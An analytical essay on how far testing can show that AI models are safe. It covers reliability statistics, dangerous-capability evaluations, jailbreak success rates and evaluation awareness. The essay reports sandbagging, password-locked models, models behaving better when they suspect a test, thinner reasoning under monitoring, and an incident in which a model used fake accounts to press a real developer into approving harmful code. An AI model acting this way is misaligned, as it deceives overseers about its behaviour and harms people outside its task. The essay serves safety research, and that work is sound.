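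Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article describes respected engineers who reject such calculations because they consider it infeasible to put probabilities on design faults and fear that trying encourages self-delusion. Other people accept that nobody can demonstrate the aviation figure and conclude that regulators are right to certify software without that demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it. If a calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence, the people deciding whether to use the system ought to know. This seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a universal limit, since Littlewood and Strigini also say that what engineers can establish varies with the system and the evidence.

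### Why the real position is worse

All these figures assume that the trials are representative and independent, that the system stays the same, and that nobody is trying to make it fail. Each assumption is doubtful for AI models.

A program's reliability depends on where people use it, and Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers could not convert a result from one environment to another. With language models, a few different words can change the environment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million tries. When the question instead asked for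 the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the estimate was 28%. This was the worst of the 25 versions, but a lab cannot know which version its users will type. Deployment simulation, which replays recorded conversations, is one attempt to make the sample more realistic.

Trials are not independent when they have too much in common. A lab could reach 30 million trials by asking a model 3,000 questions 10,000 times each, and it would learn a great deal about those questions. But if a failure depends on the question, the lab has only 3,000 independent trials, and by the rule of three as many as one question in 1,000 could still be dangerous.

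Labs also keep changing their models, and any fix may introduce new faults. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to regain confidence after a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure. A small change to ordinary software may leave most of the earlier evidence intact, but this is harder to argue for a neural network, because further training can alter the weights that the model uses for everything. If a lab keeps retraining a model until it passes a fixed set of test messages, the clean result is partly a product of the retraining.

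Finally, attackers choose their messages. Even if only one message in 10 million causes a failure, an attacker who finds such a message can send it deliberately. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same calculation as the rule of three.

Angell and colleagues tested how much repetition can achieve by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Mistakes by the model that judged the answers may explain some of the rise, since wrongly labelling one answer in 10,000 as harmful would be enough to make 63% of the requests appear to produce a harmful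 answer. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate is probably lower than one in 10,000.

### Forecasting from near misses

A clean test contains more information than the rule of three uses. Two queries may both have produced harmless answers, although one had a chance of one in a hundred of producing a harmful answer and the other a chance of one in a trillion. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has five steps:

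1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, find the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. One way is to draw many answers and count. A cheaper way is to calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence.
3. Rank the queries by p and keep the top ten.
4. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky.
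5. Draw the best straight line through the ten points, extend it to one query in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the plotted points approach a straight line at the extreme end. They support this choice with an analogy to how models improve with more training, and with the fit to their data.

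Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. A straight line on the plot means that every further tenfold increase multiplies it by the same factor. The lab can therefore forecast, without having seen a harmful answer, that the riskiest query in 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of about one in 500, and that the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of about one in 60.

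Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

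The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these tests also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers drew whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated harm. In some cases, no test query had at least a 50% chance of a harmful answer, but a later query did. The method gave warning in 75% of these cases.

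The method can fail in several ways. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample can give a noticeably different line. The sample may also be too small to reach the part of the plot where the line becomes straight. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. The method also needs near misses, and some faults may not produce any. The calendar function that ignored leap years gave 1,095 correct answers with no sign of trouble, and a model that misbehaved only when given a secret phrase might show no sign either.

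Another problem is how far the method has to extrapolate. The researchers never forecast for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking the result would have cost too much. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which they say requires only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. That is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold step, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with every tenfold increase. Butler and Finelli objected to earlier reliability models on similar grounds, since nobody can check whether a trend confirmed only at moderate reliability continues at extreme reliability.

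Later work has reduced the number of answers needed for these measurements. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 tries, a lab would normally have to draw tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives such answers often. They draw answers from this version and correct for the difference, so an answer that it gives 1,000 times as often as the real model counts for one thousandth. In their tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

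Angell and colleagues then used the estimates from 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But this was an easy test, because both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests and the second group was just over twice as large. The researchers tested small models on single questions, without extended reasoning. They suggest ways to adapt the method to longer conversations, which would also require a model of how users reply.

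## Can tests show that a system is unable to do serious harm?

No practical number of clean answers can rule out a rare disaster, so a lab may try to show something stronger, namely that its model could not cause a particular harm even if someone wanted it to. If a model is unable to break into a well-defended company network, it doesn't matter how many people use it or what they ask for. Researchers call this an inability argument:

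1. To cause the harm, the model would need a certain ability.
2. If the model had that ability, a certain test would reveal it.
3. The model failed the test, although the testers did all they could to help it succeed.
4. Therefore, the model cannot cause the harm.

The logic is sound, and for weak models the premises were easy to accept, since a chatbot that could barely write a working program was not going to take over a power station. The premises become harder to defend as models improve. One reason is that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, as Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of testing methods. A model may fail only because of how the testers ran the test.

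### Choosing what to test

The lab first has to work out what the harm would require, and it can easily overestimate this. A model that fails a test of whether it can carry out a cyberattack alone may still be very useful to a hacker who can do the parts it can't. When OpenAI studied whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats, it therefore tested people working with the model, and measured the risk by how much the model helped them beyond the resources they already had. Grey and Segerie also warn that two abilities may each look manageable when tested separately but be dangerous together.

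Testers can't let a model attack a real hospital or make a real weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that require similar abilities. Failing a proxy task is good evidence that a model can't cause the real harm only if causing that harm is at least as hard as the task. For example, someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel, but someone who loses an Olympic swimming sprint might be able to.

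If a model succeeds at a proxy task, the lab may no longer be able to argue that the model is incapable of the harm, even though this doesn't show that the harm is possible. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra difficult questions about practical work in virology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61%, against 21.6% for human experts. A novice using the model might still fail to grow a virus, but nobody could now argue that the model is harmless because it lacks the knowledge.

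For some abilities, labs don't have a good proxy. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI considered these safeguards unnecessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI based this on proxy tests and its experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess such autonomy.

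The Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied that OpenAI could not prove its claim, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It accused the company of breaking a California law, in force since January, that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy.

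No test can prove that an ability is absent, so demanding proof is unreasonable. A model can also lead a benchmark without being dangerously autonomous, because all its rivals may be weak. But the Midas Project's evidence makes it less likely that the model was far below the danger level, and if it wasn't, proxy tests are a weak basis for leaving out a precaution. The dispute over wording was also avoidable. If a lab waits to settle what a rule means until it releases a model that the rule may cover, it will seem to have chosen the convenient reading, even if it didn't.

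### Thresholds and safety margins

A lab needs to choose in advance the test result at which it will stop relying on the system's inability to do serious harm and add safeguards. It should set this threshold below the level at which it thinks the harm becomes possible. The gap is a safety margin, which has to cover mistakes in the test, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and improvements users make after release by giving the system better tools.

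Suppose a certain attack would require a model to complete tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and the lab sets its threshold at ten hours. This leaves a fourfold margin. If users later find a way to double the length of task the model can handle, the margin falls to twofold. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models since November 2023, performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. At that pace, a model released eight months later could use up the rest of the margin.

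This example makes margins look more exact than they are. The lab has to guess where the danger begins, and TeGenero's safety factor of 500 was worthless because the company had measured it from the wrong starting point. Test scores may also rise suddenly. Grey and Segerie describe FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems released in late 2024. Models could solve less than 2% of them at the time, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. A few months later, OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2% of them.

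### Bringing out a model's best

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may improve its instructions, since even trivial changes in how they format a question can change the score. They can also give it tools, let it try many times and keep the best result, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on similar tasks.

Testers also have to account for refusals, because a model that declines a task scores the same zero as a model that can't do it. In its GPT-4 study, OpenAI gave its expert participants a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. SecureBio tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, and excluded refused questions from its knowledge scores.

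Testers can also miss a dangerous ability if they make too few attempts. The AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a small company network, called The Last Ones, that takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. If the model's true success rate was three in ten, a tester would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail in a single attempt, and a 34% chance of seeing it fail three times out of three. Even after ten failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 26%, and a method that worked a quarter of the time would be very useful to an attacker.

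A limited test budget can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI plotted the number of steps each model completed against the amount of text it processed, up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). If such a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has shown only what the model can do on that budget, and an attacker with more money may get more from it.

### Could a model hide an ability?

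A poor test score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying. Deliberately performing below one's ability in a test is called sandbagging. A model might do this because its developer trained it to, perhaps to avoid costly safeguards, or because it had come to pursue a goal that a poor score would help it reach. If the model could recognise a test, it could hold back only during tests.

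Grey and Segerie report that researchers have made language models underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on general benchmarks. A lab therefore can't assume that a model's biology score reflects its full ability just because its mathematics and programming scores are normal.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models to find out whether testers could recover them. They trained the models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to restore the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples was often enough to restore it completely, and could also restore hidden abilities that the examples did not cover. Rewarding the model for its better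 attempts, without showing it any examples, also worked in many cases.

Given these results, labs can strengthen the argument that a model can't do a dangerous task by first fine-tuning it on that task or on a harmless stand-in. If the model then succeeds, it may have learned the skill during fine-tuning, so the lab may overestimate the original model's abilities, which is safer than underestimating them.

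But the researchers had created the lock themselves through ordinary training, and they knew which ability they were looking for. A model that deliberately held back without being trained to might be harder to unlock. Fine-tuning may also fail when nobody can write good examples, for example because the model's hidden ability exceeds people's own. Labs are most likely to face this problem with their strongest models.

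### How the argument expires

An inability argument applies to one model with one set of tools, and it may not hold for the next model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity but not "Critical", its top level. While developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. The company could then no longer argue inability, even though it had not established that the model had reached that level. OpenAI later reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't support a claim of inability or show how much better the next model is.

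AISI had meanwhile built a much harder network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it had stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that network, no entry point planted by its designers. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it with help from a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

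| Simulated network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

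AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time. Anyone who had taken GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as a sign that networks like this were safe from AI would have had no partial successes to warn them. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took 42.6 hours or more, so a test with a one-day limit would have recorded most or all of those runs as failures.

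AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons to doubt that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company. But they do little to show that the model is unable to do serious harm, because real networks have setup errors too, many companies have nobody watching at night, and a lab can't use its safeguards as evidence that the model itself lacks the ability.

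Another test of GPT-6 Astra gave a more reassuring result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that specialises in testing AI models for security risks, reports a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluators used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened", so both results can be right. But a lab that had seen only Irregular's results could have concluded that the model was unable to break into well-defended networks. When one reasonable test finds an ability and another doesn't, the lab should give more weight to the test that found it.

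### Relying on safeguards instead

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the lab needs a different argument. It can argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse because skilled attackers found them too difficult or expensive to bypass in tests. This argument relies on the attackers' inability instead of the model's, and it has similar weaknesses. The testers may have missed a method that someone else will find.

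A lab usually has several safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs separate programs called classifiers that scan conversations and block harmful ones. It may also watch accounts for suspicious patterns. For Astra, OpenAI applied stricter limits to accounts it considered higher risk. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one in twelve attempts still succeeded.

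One safeguard can hide the failure of another. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. In a test of whether the model would help people evade screening of synthetic DNA orders, it refused every request with production safeguards on. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous models had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

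If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have found nothing wrong. The system's only protection would then have been its classifiers, which an attacker might get past and a lab may turn off for customers it trusts. It's less clear how thorough the repair was, since SecureBio measured it with the same test that had exposed the fault.

OpenAI uses both its own staff and outsiders for red-teaming. It fixes the weaknesses they find and repeats the old attacks on new models to check that they no longer work. But finding new attacks requires new attackers, and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, holds public contests with prizes to attract them.

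### Why a low success rate is weak comfort

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt to obtain help with chemical or biological weapons will break a model's safeguards. The table below shows this chance for three models released in November 2026, and the number of attempts an attacker would need for a 95% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

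| Model | Chemical: success per attempt | Attempts needed | Biological: success per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 210 | 2.9% | 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 130 | 3.3% | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 50 | 6.2% | 50 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% rate means that about one attempt in 70 obtains a forbidden answer, which is almost no protection if an attacker can keep trying. The difference between 1.4% and 5.7% is worth having, but it only makes the attacker work about four times as long. Although many serious projects would require more than one forbidden answer, this adds limited protection because the attacker can keep each success and move on to the next question. At 1.4%, obtaining 20 separate answers would take about 1,400 attempts on average.

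However, attempts are not really independent. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 per person, and 2.8% of the messages broke the safeguards. If every message had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent only 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each.

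Some of the others may have given up early, but skill probably explains much of the gap. The average rate therefore overstates the danger from a typical novice and understates the danger from an expert. An expert can also share a working method with novices, who then no longer need the skill. The best safeguards in the contest, those of GPT-6.1 Terra, failed against 0.3% of messages, while the weakest failed against 11.4%.

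A break also need not lead to catastrophe, because the answer may be wrong or incomplete, or the attacker may be unable to act on it. Labs can also make attempts harder. If a lab closed an account after ten suspicious messages, an attacker who needed 210 would have to open 21 accounts, and might leave a trail. Judging the risk therefore requires both the success rate per attempt and the difficulty of making each attempt, and a test on a fixed set of prompts does not measure that difficulty.

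*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way of getting each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no method that worked across such requests for less than an estimated $14,000. A dollar figure is more useful than a percentage because a lab can compare it with what the attackers it worries about can afford. Having to spend $14,000 would deter most lone amateurs, but it would be little obstacle to a government or a wealthy terrorist group. The estimates also cover only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and someone may find a cheaper one.

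Labs have not agreed on how strong safeguards should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research centre GovAI, finds no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Their strength can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests using the same 542 biology questions. Most models' results hardly changed over a month, but the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. That change made the model more useful and not necessarily more dangerous, but it shows that a lab can't rely indefinitely on its launch-day results, even if the model's name stays the same.

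## Can tests show how a system will behave when it is not being tested?

Filters and account limits protect against people who want to misuse a model. They do less against misalignment, because a misaligned model may do harm during a task that no filter would block, for example by faking the results of an experiment. To estimate how likely this is, labs run behavioural evaluations, in which they give a model a choice and record what it does. The results are useful only if the model would make the same choice outside the test.

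### How the tests work

The simplest behavioural evaluations give every model the same prompts. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals check whether models follow the company's published rules for their behaviour. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. A fixed set of prompts allows these comparisons, but it reveals only the kinds of fault that its writers thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. The company also monitors its models during training and internal use, and stress-tests them through adversarial auditing. It accepts that each method has limits, and for fixed tests it discusses whether the results hold outside the test and whether models recognise that they are being tested.

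Other tests tempt the model to misbehave. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes several that OpenAI and Apollo Research have used. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task, and the testers see whether it claims to have finished. In another, it has to log measurements that exceed a required limit, and is under pressure to record false ones. In a third, the model is told that if it answers too many questions correctly, it will lose some of its abilities and its developers will not deploy it.

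Testers can also simulate a whole workplace. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, where the models could sabotage safety work. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, although two often refused to take part in some of the work.

An automated auditor can explore more situations than people have time to act out. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes the one that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. One model, the investigator, writes the instructions for the model under test, speaks as the user and invents the results of tool use. It can also write the start of the tested model's reply, or rewind a conversation and try something else. Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a separate model judged the behaviour on roughly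 30 scales. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an investigator can follow up a suspicious answer. But people still choose the starting scenarios, and the judge may overlook the same things as the investigator.

### Why a good result can mean two things

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can recognise tests and is capable of deception may try to appear harmless until its release. Its test results would look the same as those of a model that behaves well everywhere. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. If both models are certain to pass, passing any number of tests leaves the odds between them unchanged.

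In practice, a model may fail to recognize some tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 96% of tests and never mistakes a real situation for a test, it will misbehave in only 0.04% of tests. The lab will underestimate the true rate by a factor of 25, and will have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehavior in 1,000 tests.

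A model can behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone. It may have learned in training to behave better in certain kinds of situations. It may also recognise a test and misjudge what the testers want, which can make it behave worse than it ordinarily does.

### Does suspicion change what models do?

The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought…* describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025 to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues ends that its developers did not intend. The researchers used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before acting. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from about 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of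 the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, though it is unclear how much.

Models can become more aware of tests even without safety training. OpenAI's metagaming study examined a stage of o3's training that rewarded it for solving problems and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability. The researchers also looked for metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or watch the model. In recent samples of real use, they confirmed it in only about 0.01% of internal programming conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies.

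In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (June 2026) reported that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

The effect of this awareness is less predictable than the scheming study might suggest. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with similar choices in real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation did change its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was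 widest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the purpose.

These results are only partly reassuring. They suggest that OpenAI's tests made some models look worse than they were, and that a model's behavior in a test depends less on whether it suspects it is being tested than on what it guesses the testers want. A later model that guesses better could do well in the tests without behaving any better in use.

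Something like this may already have happened with Anthropic's latest model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards against misuse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a scene designed to tempt models to cheat, then added a line saying that the scene was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

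| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the added line, the new model cheated about an eighth as often as the old one, compared with more than half as often without it. peralice spent only a few days on this work, used a single scene, and calls the findings tentative. They don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's findings, because the added line told the model both that this was a benchmark and what it measured.

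AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether considering the possibility changed its behavior.

Anthropic looked for such changes in its automated audits, as cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An investigator examined each model's internal activity, and a judge decided whether awareness of testing had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Anthropic models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse this awareness made the model's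 behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to trust the model's good results.

### When a model takes real people for part of a test

Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, had done fairly well in the company's own tests. In its system card, the report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic rated its behaviour roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. But Anthropic also warned in the card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal.

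In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used false identities to press a real software developer to approve harmful code.

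Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right. A model that mistakes real people for part of a test can do the same after release, so bad results are informative even in cases where good results are not.

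Newer models behaved better in this investigation. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Testers can search it for suspicion that the situation is a test and for the motives behind a good choice. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this text can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

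It is hard to know what it means when a model's text stops showing suspicion that it is being tested. OpenAI's metagaming study compared a version of o3 from late in its problem-solving training with the deployed version, which had also had safety training.

| Test | Runs with metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9%, then 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |
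| Reason to hide an ability | 23.5%, then 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |

The change in the log test could be a real improvement, or it could mean that o3 had learned to reason about oversight without writing it down. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell which. The 95.2% figure does not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the scenario pushes the model hard towards falsifying the log. Even when o3 does write down a suspicion that it is being tested, the suspicion can be hard to find. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice.

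Newer models also need to write out less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematical problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less when they know they are being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

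If a model never writes that it suspects a test, this counts as evidence only if the lab can show that the model could not recognise a test and act on that without writing about it. The lab could train some copies to behave well only in tests, then measure how often a reader detects this from their reasoning alone. A high detection rate would be encouraging, although a model that had picked up the habit by itself might reveal less. The lab would also have to avoid punishing suspicious thoughts in training, because doing so may only teach the model to hide them.

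### Comparing runs with and without suspicion

A lab can also compare how often the model misbehaved in runs where it voiced suspicion that it was being tested and in runs where it did not. If it voices suspicion in 96% of runs, 1,000 runs leave only 40 without it. Even if the model misbehaved in none of those 40, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in such runs would be about 7%. To lower that limit to 1%, the lab would need about 300 such runs with no misbehaviour, and so about 7,500 runs in all.

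The two groups may also differ in other ways. A model is probably more likely to voice suspicion in a crude or extreme scene, where the temptation may also be stronger. In some of the other runs, the model may have been suspicious without saying so, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

A more convincing method is an experiment in which testers run the same scene twice and change only what the model has reason to believe about it, as peralice did by adding one line. Researchers can also alter the model's internal awareness of being tested. Doing this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased misaligned behaviour, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

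Such an experiment would restore confidence only if the model behaved nearly the same way in both versions, with enough runs to detect a small difference. The lab would also have to show that the change affected whether the model believed it was being tested. Adding the line "this is not a test" may well make the model more likely to believe that it is.

### Making the scene more realistic

If a model recognises tests because they are crudely made, testers can remove the clues. They can fill a simulated office with plausible files, or start from real conversations, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes. They can also base tests on real failures, as OpenAI did after incidents with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This finding is stronger evidence than a test's realistic appearance,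 because it connects test results with what happened afterwards. But the tests covered kinds of failure that had already occurred, and a new model may fail in other ways.

Labs need a way to tell whether a test scenario is realistic enough. How often the model voices suspicion is a poor measure, because a model that recognises the test but doesn't say so scores as well as one that is fooled. A stricter check would mix test transcripts with records of real use, ask the model to sort them, and reward it for correct answers. If the model did no better than chance after a serious effort to elicit its best performance, the lab would have some reason to think the model could not recognise the tests. This is another inability argument, and it would have to be made again for a more capable model.

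The lab would also need to check that the system behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. OpenAI has begun to track differences between the two, according to Hsu and Arnesen. Before release, though, the lab can measure these differences only for earlier models or for the new model's internal use, and neither measurement shows how the new model will behave with people outside the lab.

The most dangerous situations are the hardest to test realistically. A lab can imitate ordinary programming work almost perfectly, but it cannot give a model a real opportunity to disable a power grid. It has to fake one, and a capable model may look for signs that are hard to fake, such as independent news reports of its own actions. Testers could raise the apparent stakes step by step and check whether misbehaviour becomes more common. If it did not, that would be somewhat reassuring, but they would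 still be extrapolating from the highest stakes a test can imitate to real ones.

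## Can replaying past use stand in for future use?

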